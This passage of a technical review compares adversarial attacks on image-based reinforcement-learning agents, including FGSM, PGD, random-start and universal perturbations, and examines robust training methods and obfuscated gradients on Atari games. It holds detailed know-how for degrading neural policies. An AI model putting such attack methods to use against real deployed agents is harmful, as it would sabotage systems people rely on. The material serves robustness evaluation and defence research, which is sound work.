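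They trained agents to play Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders, using DQN and two algorithms that learn action probabilities directly, trust region policy optimization (TRPO) and asynchronous advantage actor-critic (A3C). All the agents used the same small network, with two convolutional layers and a layer of 256 units. For each game and algorithm, they trained five policies from different random initializations and attacked at most three, choosing only those that performed within 80% of the maximum score. This selection suits their attack loss, which treats the agent's highest-ranked action as the correct one.

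Every combination of game and algorithm was vulnerable. In many cases FGSM with ε = 0.001 cut the average reward by half or more. That budget is about a quarter of one grey level, and it can affect the agent only because the attacker alters the brightness values after they are converted from the screen into the fractions the network receives. DQN agents were more vulnerable than the others, especially on Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders.

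Huang and colleagues compared the limit per pixel with limits on the Euclidean length of the perturbation δ and on the sum of its changes. With d = 28,224 input numbers, these were, in that order,

$$\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon, \qquad \|\delta\|_2 \le \varepsilon\sqrt{d}, \qquad \|\delta\|_1 \le \varepsilon d.$$

At the same ε, the attack with the limit on the sum did the most damage.

The way they matched the limits largely explains this. Every perturbation in the budget box also satisfies the Euclidean limit, and every perturbation that satisfies the Euclidean limit also satisfies the limit on the sum. On a linear loss, the best attack under the limit on the sum is therefore at least as strong as the other two. At ε = 0.001 the sum may reach 28.2. A sign perturbation spreads this total over the whole input and moves a linear output as far as switching 28 pixels of average weight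 from black to white. The attack with the limit on the sum can switch about 28 pixels completely, and it picks those with the largest gradients. It was less obvious that this would work on a real network, because the attack computes its gradient at the clean image and such large changes move a pixel far from it.

The agents shared some weaknesses. Perturbations computed on another policy trained with the same algorithm did less damage than those computed on the target itself, and perturbations from a policy trained with a different algorithm did the least. Even these lowered the reward significantly in most games, especially at larger budgets. Under the limit on the sum, changing the algorithm barely weakened the attack in most combinations.

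FGSM was still a standard baseline nine years later. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (He, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports attacks on Breakout agents trained with DQN, A3C, TRPO and proximal policy optimization (PPO). The agents averaged between 356 and 427 points without an attack and between 34 and 41 under FGSM. Every algorithm lost at least 90% of its score, so the DQN agent fared no worse than the rest. When the attacker had to compute the perturbation on a substitute policy, the agents still scored between 118 and 130 points, about a third of their original reward. The paper limits the Euclidean length of the perturbation, so its budget is hard to compare with an ε per pixel.

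Their results also include a many-step attack other than PGD, called EDGE. It perturbs selected frames with the Carlini–Wagner method (C&W), which optimizes a small perturbation to change the network's decision. With full access to the agent, EDGE did slightly less damage than FGSM and left between 43 and 50 points. With a substitute policy, it did much more damage than FGSM and left between 57 and 61. EDGE therefore lost less of its strength with a substitute, although He and colleagues suggest that perturbations can overfit the substitute, which a longer optimization might be expected to make worse. EDGE also chooses which frames to attack, so the extra steps may not be the reason.

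### Random noise, and attacks on some of the frames

An agent that fails under FGSM might be so fragile that any disturbance of the same size would do as much harm. Kos and Song (2017) tested this in *Delving into Adversarial Attacks on Deep Policies*, using an A3C agent for Pong. The agent's input is a single frame of 42 × 42 pixels, or 1,764 numbers.

Kos and Song drew each pixel's noise uniformly between 0 and a maximum β. Noise with β up to 0.02 hardly affected the agent, while β of 0.05 or more severely reduced its reward. FGSM succeeded with far smaller changes, and most of their experiments used ε = 0.001, a fiftieth of the harmful noise level. This gap is roughly consistent with the linear argument, which gives FGSM an advantage of √n = √1,764 = 42 over random changes of ±ε. The comparison is rough because their noise could only brighten the screen, so some of the harm at β = 0.05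 may come from the overall change in brightness.

Kos and Song also mapped the agent's choices around one frame. They varied the image along two directions, the FGSM perturbation and a random direction at right angles to it, and recorded the agent's most common action at each point. The map was split into many small regions with different preferred actions. Pong has six actions but only three distinct effects (up, down and stay), and the map remained fragmented when they merged the duplicates. When small changes in any direction can switch the action, an attack hardly needs to choose its direction carefully, which may partly explain why one step is enough.

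They then tried attacking less often, still with ε = 0.001:

- Perturbing every tenth frame and leaving the rest clean was not very effective.
- Computing a new perturbation every tenth frame and reusing it on the nine frames in between worked as well as computing one for every frame.
- Perturbing a frame only when the agent's own value estimate exceeded 1.4 was very effective. The estimate is high when the agent is close to winning a point, so the attack disturbs it at the moments that matter.

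The attack guided by the value estimate perturbed 120 frames per episode on average, and the attack on every tenth frame perturbed 125. Although they perturbed almost the same number of frames, the two attacks did very different amounts of harm, so timing accounts for the difference.

On Kos and Song's agent, a sign pattern computed for one image still worked when reused on other images up to nine frames later. PGD recomputes the gradient several times for a single image, on the assumption that the first gradient soon becomes a poor guide, so a second or third step probably had little to correct on this agent.

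### FGSM and PGD on the same agents

Li, Li and colleagues (2023), in *PGN*, ran both FGSM and PGD on four image-based DQN agents. They used these attacks and C&W as baselines for a perturbation generation network, which learns to produce perturbations without computing a gradient for each frame. Every attack perturbed every frame. The paper reports average rewards over ten episodes, without standard deviations.

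| Game | No attack | FGSM | PGD, 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | −21 | −21 |
| MsPacman | 2,155 | 519 | 222 |
| SpaceInvaders | 719 | 258.5 | 179 |
| Qbert | 5,460 | 225 | 35 |

PGD left agents with less reward than FGSM did in three games and tied with it on Pong. On MsPacman, for example, the agent kept 24% of its reward under FGSM and 10% under PGD.

The comparison would show the value of extra steps only if both attacks had the same budget, which is doubtful. Li and colleagues give ε = 0.1 for FGSM, which is 25 grey levels and a hundred times the budget that halved rewards in the 2017 experiments. For PGD they give 50 iterations but no step size. They also say they limited the Euclidean length of each perturbation to 0.1. On an input of the usual size, FGSM with ε = 0.1 changes 28,224 numbers by 0.1 each, which gives a length of 16.8, so the two statements cannot both describe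 the same FGSM attack.

Their measurements of image quality point the same way. They report the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which falls as the average squared change per pixel, the mean squared error (MSE), rises:

$$\mathrm{PSNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{\text{peak}^2}{\mathrm{MSE}}$$

If the PSNRs of two attacks use the same peak value, the difference between them gives the ratio of the attacks' typical pixel changes.

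| Game | PSNR under FGSM (dB) | PSNR under PGD (dB) | Typical change under PGD relative to FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 6.06 | 7.16 | 0.88 |
| MsPacman | 10.94 | 8.05 | 1.40 |
| SpaceInvaders | 18.01 | 9.59 | 2.64 |
| Qbert | 13.23 | 9.17 | 1.60 |

In all three games where PGD did more damage, it also distorted the image more. This would be surprising if both attacks had the same budget per pixel, because FGSM moves almost every pixel by the full ε. PGD can exceed FGSM's distortion only by changing pixels that FGSM leaves unchanged, either because their gradient is zero or because they are already black or white and the step would take them out of range. If FGSM left half the pixels unchanged and PGD moved all of them by ε, the ratio of PGD's distortion to FGSM's would be √2, or 1.41. That could just about explain the ratio for MsPacman. To explain the ratio for SpaceInvaders in the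 same way, FGSM would have to leave 86% of the pixels unchanged.

All four FGSM values are also below 20 dB, the lowest PSNR possible for an FGSM image with pixels from 0 to 1 and ε = 0.1. The value for Pong corresponds to a typical change of half the brightness range. Li and colleagues may have measured PSNR on a different scale, but that would not change the ratios between the attacks. The agents' lower rewards under PGD may therefore come from larger perturbations, so the experiment is weak evidence that 50 steps work better than one.

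Li and colleagues also counted how often the agent chose the same action with and without the attack. The actions matched 0.02% of the time on MsPacman, 1.15% on SpaceInvaders and 2.10% on Qbert under FGSM, and never under PGD. FGSM had already changed nearly every action, so PGD could not gain much by changing more. Yet on MsPacman, the reward was 519 under FGSM and 222 under PGD. Unless chance explains the gap, PGD must have pushed the agent towards worse actions or into worse positions, although an attack that raises the cross-entropy loss isn't designed to do either.

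C&W changed every action on Pong and MsPacman but left rewards of −17.5 and 982, both higher than under FGSM, so the share of actions changed is only loosely linked to the loss of reward. C&W also uses the most computation of the three attacks, so more computation did not mean more damage. The extra computation is used to keep the perturbation small.

*Deep-Attack over the Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives each attack a single score that combines the harm it does with how well it stays hidden, with higher scores better for the attacker. In five comparisons under a uniform attack schedule, PGD scored higher than FGSM three times, lower once and the same once, with differences of at most 0.04. The combined score can hide a difference in harm, since a more damaging attack may lose as many points for being easier to detect as it gains for the extra damage.

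### The floor effect

On Pong, both of Li and colleagues' gradient-sign attacks reduced the agent's score to −21. A game ends when one side has 21 points, so −21 means the agent lost every point, and no attack can push the score lower. Because the weaker attack already reaches this minimum, the Pong scores cannot show any advantage the stronger one has, a problem statisticians call a floor effect.

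The score becomes insensitive well before it reaches the floor. Suppose an attack makes the agent lose each point with probability q, independently of the others. By the time the opponent has 21 points, the agent has won 21(1 − q)/q on average, so its expected score is close to

$$-21 + \frac{21(1-q)}{q}.$$

The average score is −18.7 for q = 0.9, −20.8 for q = 0.99, and −20.98 for q = 0.999. An attacker that raises q from 0.99 to 0.999 cuts the agent's chance of winning a point by a factor of ten but lowers the average score by only about 0.2. With ten games per result, chance alone produces differences nearly that large.

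*Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Tekgul and Marchal, 2021) compares FGSM with universal perturbations, which the attacker computes once, before the game, and adds unchanged to every input. A fixed perturbation is likely to be weaker than one made for the current frame. On an undefended DQN agent for Pong with ε = 0.01, FGSM and two of the three universal attacks lowered the average score to −21.0, and the third lowered it to −19.8. On Freeway, where the agent scored 34 without an attack and the lowest possible score is 0, FGSM lowered the score to 0.0 and the universal attacks lowered it to between 0.5 and 4.0. The difference between FGSM and the best universal attacks therefore shows only on Freeway.

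The attacks differed in effectiveness only when the budget was too small for them to succeed completely. Tekgul and Marchal tested budgets from 0 to 0.01 on Pong, Breakout and Freeway, with DQN, PPO and advantage actor-critic (A2C) agents. FGSM was the most effective attack overall, and their best universal attack usually came second. At ε = 0.01, every attack destroyed the performance of every agent except the PPO agent for Freeway.

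When scores are near the minimum, a larger budget doesn't always produce a lower score. Against the undefended Pong agent, FGSM gave −21.0 at ε = 0.01, −19.9 at 0.02 and −20.5 at 0.05. The larger steps may have overshot, as they can when the loss is curved, but the variation between episodes is large enough to explain the differences.

How much stronger PGD appears also depends on how the result is expressed. On Qbert, Li and colleagues' agent kept 225 points under FGSM and 35 under PGD, a more than sixfold difference. As shares of the clean reward, the losses are 96% and 99%, so the attacks look nearly equal. Both descriptions are correct, but neither shows which attack would do better at a tenth of the budget.

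An evaluator who wants to rank attacks on undefended agents can lower the budget ε until the weaker attack leaves a good part of the reward, then plot reward against budget for each attack. The smallest budget that halves the reward would be a useful summary. Li and colleagues' single budget of 0.1 is poorly suited to comparing attacks, since a fixed pattern with a budget of 0.01 was already enough to make an agent lose a game of Pong without winning a point. The evaluator can instead attack agents trained to resist, which keep more of their reward.

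### A recent benchmark without images

In *RoAd-RL*, Mohan, Kriegl and Schön (2026) present a software library meant to make such comparisons easier to reproduce. It runs attacks and defences on trained agents under one protocol and includes FGSM and PGD. For their benchmark, they trained agents with DQN, PPO and soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm for continuous actions, on two tasks, landing a spacecraft in LunarLander and driving a car in traffic in highway-v0.

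Neither task uses images. The LunarLander agent receives eight numbers, and the highway agent receives 25. The *RoAd-RL* library's PyPI page lists support for DQN agents on Atari, but the benchmark has no Atari results.

Mohan and colleagues tested budgets of 0, 0.005, 0.01, 0.025 and 0.05, with 120 episodes at each. They summarize the results as the area under the curve of reward against budget, divided by the area that the unattacked agent would give. A value of 1 means that the attack did no harm, and lower values mean a stronger attack. These are the results without a defence:

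| Task | Agent | FGSM | PGD, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | DQN | 0.793 | 0.848 |
| LunarLander | PPO | 1.282 | 1.428 |
| LunarLander | SAC | 0.967 | 0.590 |
| highway-v0 | DQN | 0.969 | 0.989 |
| highway-v0 | PPO | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| highway-v0 | SAC | 1.002 | 1.004 |

PGD was clearly stronger in only one case, the SAC agent on LunarLander. FGSM did more damage to both DQN agents. Mohan and colleagues infer that on LunarLander one step is enough to move the DQN agent's observation across a decision boundary. That would explain why FGSM works, but not why PGD does less damage.

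PGD's default settings offer a better explanation. The library takes ten steps of ε/10, as Fischer and colleagues did, so an input value that starts from the clean observation cannot reach the limit of ε if its gradient sign changes even once. The optional random start reduces the movement further. Even with constant signs, input values then end up an average of only 0.75ε from their clean values in the useful direction, the same as under random-start FGSM with a step of ε.

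The default therefore hardly tests PGD's known ability on image classifiers to correct its course and still reach the edge of the box. Ten steps of ε/4 would allow that with the same amount of computation, since they add up to 2.5ε. *Rethinking Adversarial Attacks in Reinforcement Learning from Policy Distribution Perspective* (2025) reports another case in which the number of steps alone was a poor guide to an attack's strength. Agents on three tasks, Goal, Circle and Button, kept more reward under 50-step PGD than under FGSM. With 100 steps, PGD was slightly stronger than FGSM on Goal and Button and level with it on Circle.

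The SAC result needs a separate explanation. Mohan and colleagues limit the Euclidean length of the perturbation for agents with continuous actions, so the attack differs slightly from the one on DQN. They suggest that repeated steps can exploit the smooth outputs of such policies. The loss could also be responsible, if its gradient is zero at the clean observation, where FGSM takes its only step.

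Several of the other values reflect the agents more than the attacks. The PPO agent on LunarLander earned more under attack than without one. It was a weak agent, with a best average reward of 122.5 during training compared with 273.4 for DQN, and Mohan and colleagues warn against treating its values as evidence of robustness. The PPO agent on highway-v0 scored exactly 1.000 under every attack and every defence, including defences that ruined the SAC agent's driving. A policy that takes much the same action whatever it observes would produce this result.

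Even with a better step size, these tasks would provide little evidence about image-based policies. With LunarLander's eight inputs, the budget box has only 256 corners, so a tester could try them all, whereas for an Atari agent the number of corners has more than 8,000 digits. The sign perturbation's √n advantage over random noise also shrinks with fewer inputs, and is less than 3 for LunarLander.

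### What each frame costs

Almost all the computation in these attacks goes into gradients, each of which takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. Kos and Song's attack on every tenth frame made 125 injections per episode, so an episode lasted about 1,250 frames. For an episode of that length, the costs are:

| Attack | Gradients per frame | Gradients per episode |
|---|---|---|
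| Universal perturbation, computed beforehand | 0 | 0 |
| FGSM, recomputed every tenth frame and reused | 0.1 | 125 |
| FGSM on every frame | 1 | 1,250 |
| PGD with 10 steps | 10 | 12,500 |
| PGD with 50 steps | 50 | 62,500 |

Kos and Song's attack guided by the value estimate needs about as few gradients as the one that reuses perturbations, but it also has to compute the value estimate on every frame.

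An attacker who interferes with a running agent has little time to compute each perturbation. Atari games show 60 frames per second, and after subtracting the agent's response time, Tekgul and Marchal estimate that an attacker has about 16 milliseconds on Pong. On their hardware, FGSM took 1.3 milliseconds against a DQN agent and 2.1 against PPO and A2C agents. If the time grows in proportion to the number of gradients, ten steps of PGD would take 13 milliseconds against DQN, just within the limit, but 21 against the other two, which is too slow. Fifty steps would take 65 to 105 milliseconds. *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Peng and colleagues, 2019) also classifies FGSM as fast enough for real time and C&W as too slow.

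Besides speed, such an attacker needs write access to the agent's memory, as Tekgul and Marchal point out. The agent's input consists of several recent frames, and FGSM computes a perturbation for all of them together, but the agent has already stored the earlier ones. PGD on the same input has the same problem.

An attacker without access to the network's weights needs far more computation for each gradient. Xiao and colleagues describe how such an attacker can estimate a gradient by finite differences, changing each input slightly up and down and measuring the output. This takes two queries per input, or 56,448 for a single gradient on the usual Atari input. Even one step is then far too slow for live play, so they developed a method that samples only some of the pixels.

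A tester has no such deadline, because the simulator can be paused while the attack computes. Ten episodes under 50-step PGD need 625,000 gradients. At 1.3 milliseconds each, that takes under 14 minutes, compared with 16 seconds for FGSM. *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports times of the same order for a two-stage attack that first trains a deceptive policy. Generating the perturbed observations with FGSM took less than a minute in every Atari game tested. With PGD, it took less than two minutes in Pong, SpaceInvaders and Qbert and less than ten in BeamRider. Computing time is no longer a good reason to evaluate undefended Atari agents with one step alone.

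## Four attacks on robustly trained Atari agents

Agents trained to resist attacks often keep part of their reward, so they can show differences between attacks that the floor effect hides on undefended agents. Wu and Vorobeychik, who introduced the defence bootstrapped opportunistic adversarial curriculum learning (BCL), ran four gradient-sign attacks on robustly trained DQN agents for Pong, Freeway, BankHeist and RoadRunner. They used three budgets per game and reported the reward under each attack separately. PGD usually did the most damage, but a single gradient step from a random point ruined some agents that PGD did not harm at all.

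### How the agents learned to resist

Some of the agents learned from interval bounds. Oikarinen and colleagues introduced this method for game-playing agents under the name RADIAL. For a given budget, it computes an interval for each Q-value that contains every value the network could output for any image in the budget box. The computation goes through the network layer by layer. If each input j to a unit lies within rⱼ of its value on the clean image, the unit's weighted sum lies within Σ|wⱼ|rⱼ of its clean value. Training then adds a penalty for intervals that overlap:

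$$L_{\mathrm{adv}} = \sum_y D_y \,\max\!\big(0,\ \overline{Q}_y - \underline{Q}_a + \tfrac{1}{2}D_y\big)$$

Here a is the action taken, and D_y is how much a's Q-value exceeds y's on the clean image, or zero if it doesn't. The bars mark the upper end of y's interval and the lower end of a's. The penalty is zero once the two intervals are at least half of D_y apart. RADIAL needs no attack during training, but the intervals widen from layer to layer and soon become too loose to be useful as the budget grows.

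Other agents learned from attacked frames, which Wu and Vorobeychik generated with random-start FGSM. BCL can use either kind of training. It raises the budget in steps of 1/255 and starts each phase from the best agent so far. In each phase, it usually trains several copies and keeps the best one. One variant also skips budgets that the agent already withstands. For comparison, Wu and Vorobeychik trained some agents on attacked frames at a single budget and others on a naive curriculum with only one copy per phase. They also tested the released RADIAL agents and the SA-DQN agents that Zhang and colleagues had trained to keep their top action stable.

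### The attacks and their cost

| Attack | What it does on each frame | Gradients per frame |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 30 steps with "step size 0.1" | 30 |
| Random-start FGSM | One step with α = 0.375 from one random point | 1 |
| Multi | Tries up to 1,000 random starts and keeps the first that changes the action | 1 to 1,000 |
| Multi-T | Tries 1,000 random starts and keeps the one whose resulting action has the lowest Q-value | 1,000 |

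The cost of Multi depends on how easily the action changes. If each start succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the average number of starts is

$$\frac{1-(1-p)^{1000}}{p},$$

which is 10 for p = 0.1, about 100 for p = 0.01 and 632 for p = 0.001. Multi is therefore cheap against a fragile agent and expensive against a robust one. Multi-T always needs 1,000 gradients, 33 times as many as PGD. Both also need a further forward pass per start to find out which action results. The extra waiting time can be much less than 33-fold, because a graphics processor can handle many random starts at once, while each PGD step has to wait for the one before.

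### What the step sizes imply

A step of 0.375 is about 96 grey levels. At the largest budget tested, 25/255, the box is 50 grey levels wide, so the step crosses the whole box at every budget. All three one-step attacks therefore end at a corner of the box, unless a pixel reaches black or white first, and the random start affects only where the gradient is computed.

The step size 0.375 is 1.25 times 0.3, the usual budget on MNIST, and Wong and colleagues found that a step of 1.25ε worked best for training on CIFAR-10. The value may have been carried over from MNIST without an adjustment for the smaller Atari budgets. At a budget of 10/255, a step of 1.25ε would be 0.049. Wu and Vorobeychik also used α = 0.375 to generate the attacked frames for training, so those frames had the same problem.

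The PGD step size is ambiguous. Wu and Vorobeychik repeat "step size 0.1" in the instructions published with their code, but do not say there whether this is a distance on the pixel scale from 0 to 1 or a fraction of the budget.

If the step size is a fraction of ε, each step is 0.1ε and the 30 steps add up to 3ε. A pixel can cross the full box, which is 2ε wide, and still have a third of its movement left to correct earlier steps. This configuration is reasonable by image-classification standards.

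If it is a distance, each step is 25.5 grey levels. At budgets of 5/255 and 10/255 the step is wider than the box, so PGD jumps from corner to corner up to 30 times. At larger budgets it can also stop inside the box, but each pixel can take only a few values. For example, if the attack starts from the clean image with a budget of 15 grey levels, the first step takes a pixel to +15 or −15. If the sign reverses at +15, the next step takes the pixel to −10.5, and from there it can go only to −15 or back to +15. After the first step, each pixel with a non-zero gradient can therefore take only four values, ±15 and ±10.5. The inner values are ±5.5 with a budget of 20 and ±0.5 with a budget of 25.

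There is weak evidence that the PGD step of 0.1 is a fraction of the budget. For experiments on another set of games, where the code kept pixels between 0 and 255, Wu and Vorobeychik changed the one-step α from 0.375 to 95.5 but still gave 0.1 for PGD. A fraction of the budget would not need rescaling. However, they may have quoted the PGD step on the old scale.

If the steps are 0.1ε, PGD's advantage over one-step attacks could come from finer movement, from recomputing the gradient, or from both. If they are 25.5 grey levels, finer movement cannot explain the advantage at the smaller budgets, and PGD with shorter steps might do more damage than the scores below show.

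### RADIAL under ten steps and thirty

RADIAL's original evaluation used 10-step PGD. Wu and Vorobeychik attacked the released agents with their 30-step version, and the rewards at 5/255 were much lower:

| RADIAL agent | No attack | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 30 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21.0 | 21.0 | −17.7 |
| BankHeist | 1,349.5 | 1,182.5 | 761.0 |
| RoadRunner | 44,595 | 23,820 | 7,195 |

On Pong, the same agent won every point under one attack and only about three points per game under the other. On RoadRunner, it kept 53% of its reward in the original test and 16% in the later one. Multi-T reduced the BankHeist agent's reward further, to 581.5, so even the 30-step score overstated that agent's robustness.

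The two tests may have differed in step size as well as in number of steps. If both started from the clean image and used steps of 0.1ε, only the 30-step attack could reverse a pixel's direction and still take it to the edge of the box. Whatever the cause, 10-step PGD had missed most of the damage that a gradient attack could do to the Pong agent at that budget.

### PGD against a thousand random starts

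The table gives rewards at the largest budget tested in each game. "Bounds" means interval bounds. The BCL agents trained on attacked frames come from the variant that never skips a budget. Wu and Vorobeychik ran each training method three times, and the table uses their run numbers.

| Game and budget | Agent | No attack | PGD | One random start | Multi | Multi-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoadRunner, 15/255 | SA-DQN | 45,870 | 0 | 3,575 | 105 | 55 |
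| RoadRunner, 15/255 | BCL, attacked frames, run 1 | 44,010 | 4,845 | 40,815 | 42,560 | 42,965 |
| BankHeist, 15/255 | BCL, attacked frames, run 3 | 1,285.5 | 250.5 | 1,188.5 | 1,147.0 | 1,178.5 |
| Freeway, 20/255 | BCL, attacked frames, run 2 | 34.0 | 17.4 | 33.0 | 25.4 | 24.8 |
| Pong, 25/255 | Attacked frames at 25/255 only, run 3 | 21.0 | −19.4 | 21.0 | 0.1 | −8.4 |
| RoadRunner, 15/255 | BCL, bounds, run 2 | 45,320 | 45,320 | 11,945 | 4,845 | 4,505 |
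| BankHeist, 15/255 | BCL, bounds, run 2 | 1,261.0 | 888.5 | 576.5 | 127.0 | 137.0 |
| Pong, 25/255 | BCL, bounds, run 2 | 21.0 | 21.0 | −20.7 | −21.0 | −21.0 |

In the first five rows, PGD did the most damage, often by a wide margin. The BCL agent for RoadRunner in the second row lost almost nothing under any of the one-step attacks, but PGD, using 30 gradients per frame, took away 89% of its reward. A tester who used only the one-step attacks would have called this agent robust at 15/255, even after 1,000 random starts on every frame.

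Wu and Vorobeychik observe that PGD is typically the strongest of the four attacks, except where gradients are obfuscated, and a count of their results supports this. For BankHeist and RoadRunner, they list results for all four attacks at three budgets on 40 agents trained without a RADIAL curriculum. PGD gave the lowest reward in 113 of these 120 comparisons. They also list 12 agents whose curriculum used interval bounds, in two cases followed by training on attacked frames. For these agents, PGD alone gave the lowest reward in only four of 36 comparisons.

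PGD does better with 30 gradients than Multi or Multi-T with up to 1,000, probably because where the gradients are measured matters more than how many there are. Moving to a random point in the box changes the agent's Q-values much less than a gradient-sign perturbation does. If the loss is fairly smooth, the gradients at 1,000 such points will be close to the gradient at the clean image and lead to similar corners of the box. After its first steps, PGD measures the gradient on images that have already moved the agent towards a different decision. If the gradient changes along the way, PGD can use information that the one-step attacks don't have.

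The training method gives another reason. The Pong agent in the fifth row learned from one-step perturbations at the corners of the box. It scored a perfect 21.0 under one random start at the same budget but −19.4 under PGD. This resembles the catastrophic overfitting of image classifiers trained on corner perturbations. A RoadRunner agent trained on attacked frames at 15/255 shows the same pattern, scoring 24,815 under one random start and 0 under PGD.

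A gradual curriculum reduced this problem but did not always remove it. On Pong, two of the three BCL agents trained on attacked frames without skipping kept all 21 points under every attack, even at 25/255, and the third fell no lower than 20.1. On BankHeist and RoadRunner, agents trained in the same way remained far more vulnerable to PGD than to a one-step attack. All four attacks use gradients of the agent under test, so a different kind of search might still lower the perfect Pong scores.

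### Wider search and a worse action

Multi-T has two possible advantages over a single random start. Trying many starts makes it more likely that at least one changes the action, and the attacker can then choose, from the successful starts, an action that the agent rates especially poorly. Multi has only the first advantage, because it takes the first changed action it finds. Comparing a single start with Multi therefore estimates the effect of trying more starts, and comparing Multi with Multi-T estimates the effect of choosing among the successful ones.

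Simple probabilities show when each should matter. Suppose a random start changes the action with probability p = 0.01, and one in ten of the changed actions is the worst available. One start changes the action on 1% of frames. Multi changes it on nearly every frame, but lands on the worst action on only a tenth of them. Multi-T reaches the worst action on a given frame with probability

$$1-(1-0.001)^{1000} \approx 63\%.$$

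If p is 0.95, one start already changes most actions, so Multi can improve the attack only slightly. Multi-T can improve it much more, because it finds the worst action on almost every frame.

Both cases appear in Wu and Vorobeychik's results:

| Agent and budget | One random start | Multi | Multi-T |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoadRunner, SA-DQN, 15/255 | 3,575 | 105 | 55 |
| RoadRunner, attacked frames at 5/255 only, run 3, at 15/255 | 1,590 | 1,555 | 235 |
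| Pong, attacked frames at 25/255 only, run 2, at 25/255 | 19.0 | −4.3 | −15.8 |
| Pong, BCL, bounds, run 3, at 25/255 | 20.6 | −16.6 | −6.5 |

The search caused nearly all the extra damage to SA-DQN. The further drop from 105 to 55 is smaller than the standard error of the 105 figure, which is 56. At 5/255 and 10/255, the agent kept slightly more reward under Multi-T than under Multi, but these differences are also within the uncertainty.

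The second agent, which kept only 4% of its clean reward under an attack with a single start, showed the opposite pattern. Using up to 1,000 starts made no measurable difference when the attack kept the first successful perturbation, but choosing the one with the lowest Q-value reduced the remaining reward by 85%. On the third agent, both the extra starts and the selection by Q-value strengthened the attack.

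On the last agent, Multi-T was a weaker attack than Multi. The ten-point difference is more than four times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Multi-T uses the agent's own Q-values to pick the worst action, and these may be wrong, especially for actions the agent rarely takes. The action with the lowest value on one frame may also lead to a position from which the agent recovers more easily. Multi-T is therefore a useful addition to Multi but can't replace it.

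### Obfuscated gradients

The last three rows of the large table reverse the usual order. On RoadRunner, the agent trained by BCL on interval bounds averaged 45,320 points both without an attack and under PGD at 15/255, but only 11,945 after one step from a random point. Wu and Vorobeychik attribute such results to obfuscated gradients, which are zero or misleading even though damaging perturbations exist. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner named the problem in 2018 in work on defences for image classifiers.

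The exact match between the two scores suggests that the agent took the same actions in both evaluations. Wu and Vorobeychik fixed the games' random seeds during evaluation, so an agent that takes the same actions earns the same reward every time. Another RoadRunner agent, from the first run, scored 41,045 with a standard error of 1,289 on clean frames, and exactly the same under PGD at 5/255, 10/255 and 15/255. PGD almost certainly did not change any of the agent's actions in those 20 episodes. Multi-T cut the same agent's reward to 6,350 at 15/255.

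For the Pong agent, Wu and Vorobeychik found gradients that were "nearly zero almost everywhere". A small gradient alone should not stop an attack that uses only the gradient's sign, because the step length does not depend on the gradient's size. The attack fails if the gradient is exactly zero, or so weak that its sign reflects tiny local variations and does not predict the effect of larger changes.

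Training on interval bounds could produce such gradients. A common unit in these networks outputs zero when its weighted sum is negative, and otherwise outputs the sum. If the sum is negative throughout the box, the output stays at zero, which narrows the intervals in later layers and lowers the RADIAL penalty. The unit's gradient is then also zero. An attacker with a larger budget than training used may be able to make the sum positive, but the gradient at the clean image does not reflect this. Wu and Vorobeychik did not test this mechanism, but it would explain why agents of this kind withstood every attack at smaller budgets and failed abruptly at larger ones.

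A policy with one pixel shows the effect. Let b be the change to the pixel in units of the budget, and suppose that the agent keeps its action while

$$h(b) = 1 - 10\,\max(0,\ b-0.8)$$

is positive. Up to b = 0.8 the gradient is zero, so PGD from the clean image never moves, however many steps it takes. A random start lands above 0.8 with a probability of 10%. There the gradient points towards b = 1, and one large step ends with h = −1 and a changed action. A hundred random starts would almost certainly include a success.

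PGD could do the same if it started from random points. Wu and Vorobeychik describe FGSM as PGD with a single iteration and α = ε, which is correct only if PGD starts from the clean image. Their 30-step attack probably started there too. If so, it may have failed on these agents more because of its starting point than because it took many steps, and PGD with random restarts, which they did not include, might have found what the one-step attacks found.

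The results also qualify the paper's claim that Multi-T was the strongest attack in many cases with obfuscated gradients. In the 36 comparisons on BankHeist and RoadRunner, Multi-T alone gave the lowest reward 13 times and Multi alone did so six times, while most of the rest were ties. At 15/255 on RoadRunner, Multi-T was always the strongest of the four attacks, but its lead over Multi was always less than two standard errors. When gradients are obfuscated, finding a starting point with a usable gradient seems to matter more than choosing the worst action.

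Obfuscated gradients also get in the way of training. An agent can't learn from attacked frames if the attack no longer changes its behaviour, and Wu and Vorobeychik blame this for their failure to continue training the Pong agent on attacked frames after the curriculum on bounds. They could not continue it on Freeway either, and suggest that the agent trained on bounds may already have been as robust as training on attacked frames could make it. The second stage worked on BankHeist and RoadRunner, with these results at 15/255:

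| Agent | PGD | One random start | Multi | Multi-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist, bounds only | 931.0 | 1,043.5 | 228.5 | 248.0 |
| BankHeist, bounds, then attacked frames | 961.5 | 1,190.5 | 1,166.0 | 1,169.0 |
| RoadRunner, bounds only | 41,045 | 12,120 | 7,970 | 6,350 |
| RoadRunner, bounds, then attacked frames | 42,490 | 44,115 | 27,500 | 25,325 |

On BankHeist, the extra training removed most of the damage from many random starts and made PGD the strongest attack again. It also helped on RoadRunner, but PGD still left the clean reward of 42,490 unchanged. Wu and Vorobeychik used a learning rate a thousand times smaller there because the usual one reduced the clean reward, so the second stage may have changed the network too little to restore useful gradients. This agent's score of 25,325 at 15/255 is the best in their RoadRunner experiments, but since PGD had no effect on the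 agent, a better attack might reduce its score well below that.

Oikarinen and colleagues turned to bounds partly because stronger attacks had broken 13 published defences based on heuristics. Bounds can support a guarantee when a tester computes them for the image and budget in question. Training on bounds gives no such guarantee for new images or larger budgets, and in these experiments it produced agents on which a standard attack failed but simpler ones succeeded.

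### When a larger budget leaves more reward

The box for a larger budget contains every perturbation from the box for a smaller one. An attacker with a budget of 20/255 could reuse a perturbation from 15/255, so the reward under the best possible attack can never rise with the budget. The measured reward sometimes did. For one Freeway agent trained on a naive curriculum with bounds, Wu and Vorobeychik report:

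| Attack | 10/255 | 15/255 | 20/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 25.4 | 15.8 | 13.0 |
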